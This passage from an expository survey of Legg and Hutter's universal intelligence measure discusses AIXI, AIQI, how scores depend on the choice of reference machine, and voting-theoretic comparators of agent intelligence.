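| Weighted sum | | | 0.45 | 0.125 |

The generalist scores 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.45, out of a possible 0.875. The specialist is perfect in C but scores only 0.125. However, a specialist that was perfect in A and useless elsewhere would score 0.5, more than the generalist. The formula has no term for breadth itself. Breadth is an advantage only if no single environment has most of the weight, which depends on the reference machine.

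### Ranking simple agents

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against intuition by ranking a series of agents. They consider an agent that chooses its actions at random the least intelligent, leaving aside agents that try to do badly. It still earns a lot in environments that reward any action, but it never exploits even a simple regularity.

Deep Blue has a very high value in chess, but the weight of chess is small, and Legg and Hutter assume that Deep Blue's value is low in every other environment. This assumption affects its score more than its performance in chess does. An agent needs an action for every possible history, and Deep Blue's designers specified none for environments other than chess. If someone supplied random actions for those environments, Deep Blue would score slightly above the random agent.

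The next agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action. It takes the action with the best average 90% of the time and a random action 10% of the time. Legg and Hutter rank this agent above Deep Blue and the random agent because many environments, both simple and complex, have some regularity that such a table can capture. They say it does better than the random agent in almost all environments.

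Their next example, the environment that rewards alternating between up and down, is an exception. The reward for a change of action is 2^(−k) in cycle k. The first possible reward comes in cycle 3, after two actions, so an agent that always alternates earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4. The random agent alternates half the time, so its expected total is 1/8.

The table-keeping agent does worse than that, with an expected total of about 0.09 if its averages start at zero and it breaks ties at random. If its first reward comes after it chooses down, down then has the highest average in the table, so the agent mostly repeats down and earns nothing until it happens to explore.

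An agent with a longer memory, whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, can learn to alternate. The benefit is modest, because half of the total reward is available in cycle 3, before any agent has had a chance to learn. Even if this agent alternated from its first reward onwards whenever it was not exploring, its expected reward would be only 0.16. Legg and Hutter argue that the agent with the longer memory can adapt to every regularity that the simpler agent can, and so generally earns more. But a larger table takes longer to fill, so where the short memory is enough, the agent with the longer one learns more slowly and may earn less.

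The last simple agent also looks ahead, which helps in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom of the slide, an agent can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4) in cycle k, or climb, for a reward of 0. From the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, for a reward of 2^(−k), where k is the cycle in which it slides. Over a whole run, an agent that always rests earns 1/32, and one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/6, more than five times as much. The two agents that consider only the next reward stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs. The look-ahead agent maximises the expected sum of the next two rewards, so it climbs once it has recorded in its table what follows a climb.

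(Strictly, the finite set of percepts rules out rewards that keep halving, but paying out in a single random cycle solves this, as it does for discounting.)

One can calculate the rewards in these two environments exactly, but none of the rankings by Υ has been proved. A proof would have to compare two agents across the whole weighted sum, and Legg and Hutter say only that the better agent has the higher value "in general". They admit that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which one scores higher. They also leave open how well a person would score. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

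### The universal mixture and AIXI

We can also read Υ as an agent's expected reward in a lottery. A tester picks an environment at random, using the weights as probabilities, and does not tell the agent which one it is. In the toy case, the tester picks A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 1/8. With the remaining probability of 1/8, the tester picks no environment and the agent gets no reward. The generalist's expected reward is then 0.45, the same as its score.

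To the agent, this lottery is a single environment, the universal mixture ξ. It assigns each sequence of percepts the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual environments assign to it:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(percepts | actions).

An expected reward is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Averaging the probabilities across environments therefore averages the values with the same weights, so V(π, ξ) = Υ(π). Leike and Hutter include this equation in their definition of Υ.

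AIXI is the agent with the highest value in ξ, so it also has the highest Υ. It begins with a degree of belief of 2^(−K(μ)) in each environment μ and multiplies this by the probability of the percepts so far in that environment. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. As Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI maximises Υ by definition. Its top score is therefore no evidence that Υ measures intelligence well, especially since Hutter designed the order relation from which Υ derives to reflect AIXI's equations.

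A highest score exists only if there is a best policy, and Hutter's immortal agent showed that bounding total reward does not guarantee one. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by discounting rewards. In their version, every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1, because the class of environments contains a "heaven" that always gives reward 1 and a "hell" that always gives 0. An agent that minimises its expected reward gets the lowest score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward r by 1 − r turns one problem into the other.

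An agent with the highest Υ may still do poorly in some environments. Legg and Hutter cited a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. But the theorem applies only to classes of environments for which a single policy eventually becomes optimal in every environment. Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments does not meet this condition. AIXI has to start collecting reward early, so it may explore too little and never discover a better option.

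### A universal agent without a model of the environment

Unlike AIXI, which predicts its percepts and plans ahead, Kim and Lee's agent AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) predicts only its own return for each action it could take now. The return is the discounted reward over the next H steps. AIQI starts with many candidate predictors and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except on a small fraction of steps, when it acts at random. A return can't be calculated until H steps later, so AIQI learns from returns recorded at intervals of at least H steps.

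Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best possible, both in each environment of the class and in the mixture ξ. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem's settings have the agent act randomly in at most one step in 2,000. Earlier agents with proven guarantees of this kind all relied on a model of the environment, so the result shows that near-optimal behaviour in the long run does not require one.

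The proof depends on a "grain of truth" condition, which requires AIQI's candidates to include the true probabilities of its returns. But these probabilities depend on AIQI's behaviour, and therefore on the candidates. One way to satisfy this condition is to use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

AIQI's long-run guarantee doesn't ensure a high Υ, because Υ counts rewards from the first cycle onward, and an agent that becomes nearly optimal late may have lost most of the reward by then. AIXI has the highest Υ but lacks that guarantee. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, for any margin below 1/4, no deterministic agent, AIXI included, can eventually stay within that margin of the best value in every computable environment.

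AIXI does better than AIQI when learning from a history that another policy generated. If some policy can become optimal from such histories in a given class of environments, AIXI can too. AIQI may fail because the returns in that history reflect the other policy's behaviour.

### What programs can and cannot achieve

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program of c bits could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above n, and print it. Describing n takes only about log n bits, so if n is much larger than c, the longer program is still shorter than n bits. But it prints a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

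A program can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. A shorter program that is still running might print x later, and there is no general way to tell whether it will. An upper estimate of K gives a lower estimate of the weight 2^(−K). Wyeth and Hutter showed that values can also be approached from below if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. A program can therefore produce better and better lower estimates of a computable agent's score under a version of Υ that includes environments that may stop, but there is no general way to tell how close these estimates are.

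AIXI is not computable either, so no computable agent has exactly the highest score. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that a nearly optimal version is limit-computable, at least with a suitable definition of value. This means a program can keep revising its choice of next action until it settles on the right one, but it never signals that it has finished.

Even so, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to any attainable score. To prove this, Leike and Hutter use an agent that copies the target agent's first k actions from a lookup table and can do anything afterward. Two agents that act identically for k steps can differ in value by at most the share of the discount weight that falls later. With a discount factor of 0.95, that share is below 0.01 after 90 steps. If there are three possible percepts, the table needs more than 10^42 rows. No program could fill it in by computing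 AIXI's actions exactly, so the theorem shows that such an agent exists but not how to build it.

The proof relies on discounting, which the 2007 definition does not use. Without discounting, a copy that runs for long enough still gets close to the highest score, because it collects nearly all of the target's expected reward and can't lose any of it afterwards. The argument fails for a target with a lower score, because the copy may go on to earn much more than the target.

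The philosopher Ned Block used an imagined lookup table to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that a similar table that copies AIXI would count as highly intelligent, because an agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems and they don't care how it does so.

A weighting can leave a gap between the lowest and highest scores where no agent scores. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads to heaven or hell. Their agents are deterministic, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The gap disappears under the 2007 definition, which lets agents use chance, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose its first action would score about one half.

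### Do simple environments decide the score?

Alexander objects that Υ is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those with a complexity of 100 or less.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains that fewer than 2^(u+1) objects can have a complexity of u or less, because there are few short programs. Fewer than 2^101 environments therefore have a complexity of 100 or less, while infinitely many have a higher complexity.

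His claim about the score is less certain. A single environment of complexity 200 has the negligible weight 2^(−200), but there are a great many such environments. According to *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, the number of n-bit strings with the greatest possible prefix complexity is at least a fixed fraction of 2^n. That greatest complexity is n + K(n), give or take a constant, because a program needs the n bits themselves and a description of n to know where they end. Up to a constant factor, the combined weight of these strings is

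2^n × 2^(−n − K(n)) = 2^(−K(n)).

So although each string has a small weight, the large number of strings mostly makes up for this. The same is true of environments, since for every string there is an environment that displays it to the agent.

The combined weight falls as K(n) grows, and K(n) grows slowly. A bound in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* implies that K(n) is at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. The combined weight is therefore at least a constant times 1/(n (log n)²). It can't be much greater for every n, because K(n) exceeds log n + log log n + log log log n infinitely often, as an exercise in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) asks students to show. If it didn't, the weights would add up to infinity.

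The table compares two ways the total weight at each level of complexity could fall. In the first, the weight halves from one level to the next, as in the toy case with one environment per level. In the second, the weight is exactly proportional to 1/(n (log n)²), starting at n = 2.

| Level | Share of weight above it if the total halves at each level | Share of weight above it under the slower fall |
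|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 100 | Less than 10^(−27)% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Less than 10^(−290)% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 3% |

These percentages are only illustrations, because the constants depend on the reference machine, but environments of complexity above 100 can easily account for a tenth of the total weight. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by running through programs from short to long, arguing that the short ones contribute by far the most. Under the slower fall, going from 100 to 1,000 bits would reduce the missing share only from 10% to 7%.

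Alexander's objection still has some merit. Suppose a tester picks at random one of the environments whose numbers in the list have exactly n bits. The random choice and the environment it selects together form a single computable environment, whose program needs little more than a description of n. An agent's value in this environment is the average of its values in all 2^n environments. For n = 1,000,000, describing n takes about 30 bits plus a fixed overhead. An agent's average performance across a huge number of complex environments therefore equals its performance in one fairly simple random environment, so complex environments taken together test much the same abilities as simple random ones.

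Mastering one complex task adds almost nothing to Υ. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect play contributes at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score.

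## Choosing the reference machine

The weights in Υ come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. In the toy case with three environments, A has complexity 1 and C has complexity 3. On a second machine, it could be the other way round:

| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
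| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Score on machine 1 | | | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| Score on machine 2 | | | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agents behave exactly as before, but the specialist is now ahead.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how to build a universal machine that gives half of the weight to any chosen environment. Suppose the environment is chess against a fixed opponent. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" produces this environment. If a program starts with eleven zeros, the new machine runs the remaining bits as an ordinary universal machine would. All other programs do nothing. The new machine is universal because it can still run everything the ordinary one can. But chess has a weight of 1/2, while the programs for all other environments are eleven bits longer than on the ordinary machine, so those environments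 have a combined weight of at most 1/2,048.

An agent's score on this machine is half its value in chess plus at most 0.0005. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a simple agent that keeps a table of average rewards, but Deep Blue would score far higher than that agent on this machine.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

According to the invariance theorem, the complexities that two universal machines assign to the same environment differ by at most a constant c, which is 2 bits in the toy case. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so changing the machine can multiply or divide an agent's score by up to 2^c. One agent's score may fall by this factor while another's rises by it, so the theorem guarantees that their ranking stays the same only if one score is more than 4^c times the other. In the toy case, the ratio would have to exceed 16, but the generalist's score of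 0.45 is only 3.6 times the specialist's 0.125.

With larger constants, the theorem doesn't guarantee any ranking. Some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does, and if one of them has a 50-bit program, every agent scores at least 2^(−50). No agent scores more than 1, so one score can be at most 2^50 times another, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the order of any two agents once c reaches 25.

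The constant causes few problems elsewhere in the theory. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually prove only theorems that are true for every universal machine.

Prediction also depends less on the machine over time. Ray Solomonoff's method, which AIXI extends to acting, predicts a sequence by considering all programs that could have produced it, with more weight on the short ones. If the sequence is computable, the number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of its complexity, so changing the machine raises this limit only by a constant, however long the sequence is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reports that defenders of the method use results like this to argue that, although different machines give different predictions at first, the differences fade as data accumulate.

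*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends this to trained predictors, for which the constants can be very large. If a predictor approximates the mixture for one machine with an error of η, testing it on the mixture for another machine adds an error on the order of c + 4^c × η. For c = 10, this multiplies η by more than a million.

Υ gives each agent a single score, and the reference machine fixes the weights before the interaction begins, so there is no long run in which the constant could become irrelevant.

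### Equal weights and no free lunch

If all environments had the same weight, program lengths would not matter and the measure would not need a reference machine. Equal weights are impossible for infinitely many environments, but they can work for finitely many. Hibbard tried this with finite state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He didn't think a finite model was too restrictive, because by one estimate the physical universe contains no more than 10^90 bits.

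Hibbard considered only machines that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of Wolpert and Macready's (1997) no-free-lunch theorem, under which all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems.

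The proof pairs up the machines. Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1. For any state and action, each machine has a partner that is identical except that it gives the opposite reward for that action in that state. The agent can't tell the two apart until it has taken that action in that state, so it is equally likely to take it in both, and its average reward for doing so is 1/2. Hibbard had to exclude repeated states because an agent that returned to a state could use the reward it remembered. He considered this exclusion realistic because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the universe from ever returning to exactly the same state.

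If all environments have equal weight, the past contains no information about the future. An agent that has been rewarded a hundred times for the same kind of action has no reason to expect a reward the next time. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Giving more weight to short programs achieves this, but his chess machine shows that this weighting is not enough, because a single environment can still dominate the score.

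Hibbard therefore proposed writing the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from having most of the weight. The actions and observations would be numbers, so that an agent could recognise situations that were similar but not identical to earlier ones. In the shorter version that he published in 2009, he added an argument that his reviewers had discouraged. Short programs deserve more weight when they are possible explanations of data, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer programs arguably deserve more weight because they are harder. His finite model allows this, since the weights don't have to shrink as environments become more complex.

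This proposal seems sensible, but someone still has to choose the language and the limits. Hibbard admitted that the choice ultimately depends on intuitions that people develop in the physical world.

### Machines that favour a chosen agent

Hibbard also wanted to find a universal machine on which all agents have nearly the same Υ. This was difficult because Υ counts each environment once, however many programs produce it. In 2015, Leike and Hutter found such a machine for agents with a finite lifetime of m cycles, using a version of the universal mixture that counts all programs for an environment.

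Suppose an agent has two possible actions. On Leike and Hutter's machine, every program starts with m extra bits, one for each cycle. If the bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before it passes the agent's choice to the environment. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so whichever action the agent picks, the environment is equally likely to receive either. The agent's choices therefore have no effect on its expected reward, so every agent is optimal. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the indifference prior. They consider the machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits. The machine also depends on m, so if agents live longer than m cycles, their later actions matter again.

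Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, favours one policy over all others. Let π be any computable policy and ξ any universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. At the first departure from π, the agent goes to "hell" and gets no reward from then on. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Since ξ′ still contains some of ξ, it gives every environment a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture as well.

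An agent that maximises its expected reward under ξ′ will follow π as long as the expected future reward from following π is above ε. Both parts of the mixture give the agent the same expected reward if it follows π. If it departs from π, ν gives it no reward, and the other part has only ε/(1 + ε) of the total weight, so the agent's expected reward is less than ε.

For example, let π be the policy of doing nothing, with a score of 0.3 on the ordinary machine, and let ε be 1/1000. Under the dogmatic prior, doing nothing scores about 0.15. Any agent that starts with a different action scores at most 0.0005, however clever it is.

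AIXI's behaviour also depends on the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter show with examples that use dogmatic priors. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π then also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between several slot machines, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get stuck on any one that sometimes pays.

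From these constructions they derived three results about Υ, all for discounted rewards:

- Some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum. Some computable policy has a score close to the lowest possible one, and a dogmatic prior for that policy makes AIXI copy it for long enough that the remaining rewards hardly count.
- Any given AIXI scores close to zero on some machine. This happens if 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where the first action leads to heaven or hell, and AIXI's first action is the one that leads to hell.
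- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores as close as one likes to the maximum on some machine.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) sums up the problem by saying that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. More precisely, Leike and Hutter proved that it can make an agent almost optimal. If the agent's lifetime is finite, a suitable machine can make any policy exactly optimal, even an incomputable one.

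### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property for every universal prior, which seemed to support AIXI whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments.

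To see why, suppose a rival does better than π in some environment. The two agents must then choose different actions after some shared history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces the percepts in this history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes π's action and no reward if it doesn't. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival isn't at least as good as π everywhere. The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so a program can produce it even if π is incomputable.

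One can construct an environment that favours the rival in the same way. Hibbard's method can then give either environment half of the weight and leave almost nothing for the rest. So for any two agents that ever act differently after the same history, the first ranks higher under some machine and the second under another. This also holds for agents that use chance, because if their probabilities differ, each has some action that it is more likely to take than the other is. Υ therefore doesn't objectively rank any pair of agents that behave differently, unless there is a reason to prefer some machines to others.

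### The search for a natural machine

Most researchers would reject Hibbard's chess machine as contrived. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a universal machine natural if it has no extreme biases, but this criterion is hard to make precise.

Hibbard notes that Legg and Hutter discussed limiting the reference machine's complexity, but that complexity depends on which machine is used to measure it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one. On the natural machine, a string of zeros is simpler than a string that starts with zeros and continues with ones, while on the gruesome machine the order is reversed. Without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, someone who has seen only zeros has no reason to expect another zero.

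Rathmanner and Hutter suggest agreeing on one reference machine, then counting another machine as natural if the reference machine can imitate it with a short compiler, a program that translates between them. One could also require a short compiler in the other direction. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the compiler lengths for their bad machines, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds the machine behind its "Gödel prior". In the table, U is the ordinary machine and PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers.

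| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

The indifference prior shows why simulation in both directions matters. For a lifetime of m = 1,000 cycles, running U on the bad machine takes up to 1,000 extra bits. The length of the program that runs the bad machine on U depends on K(m), which is small because the number 1,000 has a very short description.

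The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. If ε is 1/1000, U's programs need only 10 extra bits on the bad machine. In the other direction, the compiler's length depends mainly on the policy, and a policy such as doing nothing has a very short program. A limit on compiler length therefore excludes dogmatic priors for complicated policies but not for simple ones. A limit below 10 bits would exclude this example, but also ordinary programming languages, because an interpreter for one written in another usually takes thousands of bits. As Leike and Hutter point out, the test only shifts the problem to the choice of the first reference machine.

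In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. A universal computer that reads random bits will sometimes start to emulate another universal computer, which may then emulate a third, and so on, forming a random walk among all universal computers. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, called a stationary distribution, those shares would be natural weights for the computers. But Müller proved that no such distribution exists. He constructed an infinite sequence of computers, each of which emulates the next with a high probability that quickly approaches 1 along the sequence. The walk can therefore follow the sequence forever and never return. Müller thought the reason for this failure made it likely that every other attempt to remove the additive constants would fail too.

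Another idea is to average over all universal machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, does this for prediction by weighting the machines with a "hyperprior". He proved that the average is itself a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture is such an average. Averaging therefore leaves the set of possible mixtures unchanged, and the result depends on the choice of hyperprior instead of the choice of machine.

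In the toy case, the ranking by Υ depends on the weights of the two machines. If both have a weight of 1/2, the generalist scores 0.375 and the specialist about 0.31. If the second machine has a weight of 3/4, the specialist scores 0.41 and the generalist 0.34.

Young calls his theorem a partial answer to the question of natural machines. If some machines are better for prediction, a definition that allows arbitrary weights doesn't identify them. He also shows that the hyperprior can learn from data. After each example, machines that predicted it well gain weight relative to the others, which has the same effect as switching to a better machine. If the hyperprior gives the right distribution a weight of 2^(−1000), the total excess error is less than 1,000 bits however many examples there are, which is less than 0.001 bits per example over a million examples.

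This is probably the most promising of the recent results, since it suggests a way to fit the machine to the world instead of choosing it by intuition. But it applies to sequence prediction, and weighting environments for Υ would also require data on what happens after actions nobody has taken.

Fixing the machine before anyone designs the agents would also help. Building a dogmatic prior requires a description of the favoured policy, so nobody could rig the machine for a policy that doesn't exist yet. The machine could still be biased by accident, and designers could still build agents to suit it.

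### Practice and exploration

One could also let agents practise before scoring begins. Hibbard raised this option in 2008 because an intelligent agent usually needs time to learn a new environment. He added that speed of learning is part of intelligence too, and delayed scoring would not measure it.

More observations help a predictor overcome a bad choice of machine because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. With the dogmatic prior for ε = 1/1000, AIXI starts with a 99.9% probability that any departure from the policy π leads to hell. As long as it follows π, the environment with the punishment and the mixture without it predict the same percepts, so nothing AIXI observes can change this probability, even after a million cycles. With any reference machine, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but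 it may never learn that another policy would do better.

Practice also leaves the weights in Υ unchanged. The weights would matter less if an agent eventually did almost as well as possible in every environment, because it would then get close to the best score still available to it on any machine. Researchers call this property asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. The weak form only requires the average gap over time to shrink to zero.

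Bayesian agents such as AIXI become asymptotically optimal in some smaller classes of environments, whatever their prior. They do so in ergodic Markov decision processes, where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, if their horizon grows without limit. In the class of all computable environments, AIXI explores too little to be even weakly asymptotically optimal.

The usual remedy is to add exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) is weakly optimal in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) mention Thompson sampling as another option in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that were the real one. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI explores by acting at random on a small share of steps.

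An exploring agent has to depart from π to find out whether doing so really leads to hell. Leike and Hutter write that BayesExp has to take actions that it "knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't penalize mistakes that an agent can't recover from. In Hutter's example of two environments with opposite traps, an agent whose first action is wrong never gets any reward. But no policy could do better after that action, so the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal. An agent can even meet the definition by deliberately entering traps, as long as the best policy inside them is simple.

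Even without these problems, asymptotic optimality couldn't replace Υ. An agent either has the property or doesn't, so the property can't rank agents within either group. It also allows any amount of bad performance during an initial period, and a person or a real machine may not last beyond that period.

### Scores on a stated machine

Work in 2025 and 2026 has not produced a generally accepted natural reference machine. Meulemans and colleagues fix one universal machine as their reference, and Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's optimality as relative to the universal prior.

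Once the reference machine is fixed, Υ gives every agent a definite score and can rank any two agents. Leike and Hutter's theorems do not affect this. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and the same is true of Υ, so a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it specifies the machine.

Additional requirements, such as symmetry, can narrow the choice of machine. On a symmetric machine, an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. Researchers could also test agents on several machines to see how often their ranking changes.

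A ranking on one machine sometimes holds on others. If compilers of at most c bits translate between two machines in both directions, an agent that scores more than 4^c times as high as another on the first machine also scores higher on the second. For c = 3 the factor is 64, so an agent that scores 0.7 on the first machine will outscore, on the second, any agent that scores less than 0.01 on the first.

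## Ranking agents without a weighted sum

Because the weights in Υ depend on the reference machine, a measure that needs no weights would be convenient. The simplest would score agents by their reward in a single, sufficiently demanding environment. Alexander ruled this out for deterministic agents and environments, because an agent that blindly repeats another agent's actions receives the same percepts and so earns the same reward. For example, if a chess program never varies its replies, anyone can beat it by memorising the moves of a grandmaster who has beaten it.

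A measure of intelligence needs infinitely many environments and some way to combine the results, because an agent could match another agent π in a finite number of them by memorization. For example, it could store every history that π goes through in ten environments, along with π's next action each time. It would then match π in all ten but might fail in an eleventh.

### Environments as voters

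Alexander builds an intelligence comparator by holding an election between two agents. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same.

The obvious way to count the votes is by majority, but majorities can go in circles. Suppose three agents, π, ρ and σ, earn these rewards in three environments:

| Environment | π | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
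| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

π does better than ρ in A and C, ρ does better than σ in A and B, and σ does better than π in B and C. A majority therefore ranks π above ρ, ρ above σ, and σ above π. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle like this because it gives each agent a number. With equal weights, these three agents would tie.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such cycles among real language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Their voters were metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length. On the formal logic exam, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers.

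Averaging each agent's ranks avoids cycles, but adding one agent can change the order of two others. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models in world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it worsened Claude's rank for speed but not GPT-3.5's.

### Arrow's theorem and infinitely many voters

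The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all such problems if the number of voters is finite. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, gives an exact statement. A voting rule takes each voter's ranking of three or more options and returns a ranking for the group. It has to work for every possible combination of rankings, and Arrow wanted it to meet three conditions:

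- Unanimity: if every voter prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is no single voter whose preferences the group always adopts.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all three conditions. Majority voting can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking, so it does not count as a rule in this sense. Averaging the ranks violates independence. The theorem does not apply to Υ because Υ uses the sizes of the rewards, which rankings leave out.

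One way around the theorem is to stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of rankings. For example, cycles can't occur if the agents can be arranged in a line so that each voter's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its top-ranked agent. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them the rankings had this structure in all 57 subjects. Rankings from a universal class of environments are unlikely to have it, because for almost any behaviour the class includes an environment that rewards it.

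Alexander instead relies on the number of environments being infinite. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's conditions are compatible if there are infinitely many voters. Under any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence, some blocs of voters are decisive, meaning that the group prefers x to y whenever everyone in the bloc does. Kirman and Sondermann (1972) proved in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* that the decisive blocs always form an ultrafilter.

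An ultrafilter on a set of voters is a collection of blocs, which we can think of as the winning blocs, with four properties:

1. The empty bloc does not win.
2. A winning bloc still wins if more voters join it.
3. For any bloc, either it wins or the bloc of all the other voters does.
4. The overlap of two winning blocs also wins.

The fourth property is strange for an election. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, illustrate it with a country where the Dog party wins in 2021 and the Cat party wins in 2022, with the same electorate. The people who switched from Dog to Cat would then be enough to win the next election, even if everyone else voted against them. But the property prevents cycles. The cycle in the example with three environments arises because {A, B} and {A, C} are both majorities but their overlap {A} is not.

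Arrow's theorem follows from these properties. Suppose we split eight voters into two groups of four. By property 3, one group wins. We then split that group into two pairs. If the first pair doesn't win, the other six voters do. The overlap of those six with the winning group is the second pair, so the second pair wins. Splitting the winning pair in the same way leaves one voter who wins alone. This voter must belong to every winning bloc, since otherwise two winning blocs would have an empty overlap, and is therefore a dictator.

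With infinitely many voters, this splitting may never end. An ultrafilter is free if no single voter wins alone. Otherwise, it consists of all the blocs that contain one particular voter, who is a dictator. In Alexander's election, a dictator would mean judging agents by a single environment, which his lemma shows to be inadequate, so he needs a free ultrafilter.

### The ultrafilter comparator

To define his comparator, Alexander chooses an infinite list of deterministic environments μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, together with an ultrafilter on their numbers. He calls the pair an electorate. Agent π is more intelligent than agent ρ if the set

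{n : V(π, μₙ) > V(ρ, μₙ)}

is a winning bloc. It is less intelligent if the environments in which it earns less form a winning bloc, and equally intelligent if those in which both earn the same do.

Exactly one of these three cases holds for any two agents. The three sets don't overlap, so if two of them won, the empty set would win too, which isn't allowed. If none of them won, their complements would all win by property 3, and so would the overlap of those complements. But every environment belongs to one of the three sets, so that overlap is also empty and can't win.

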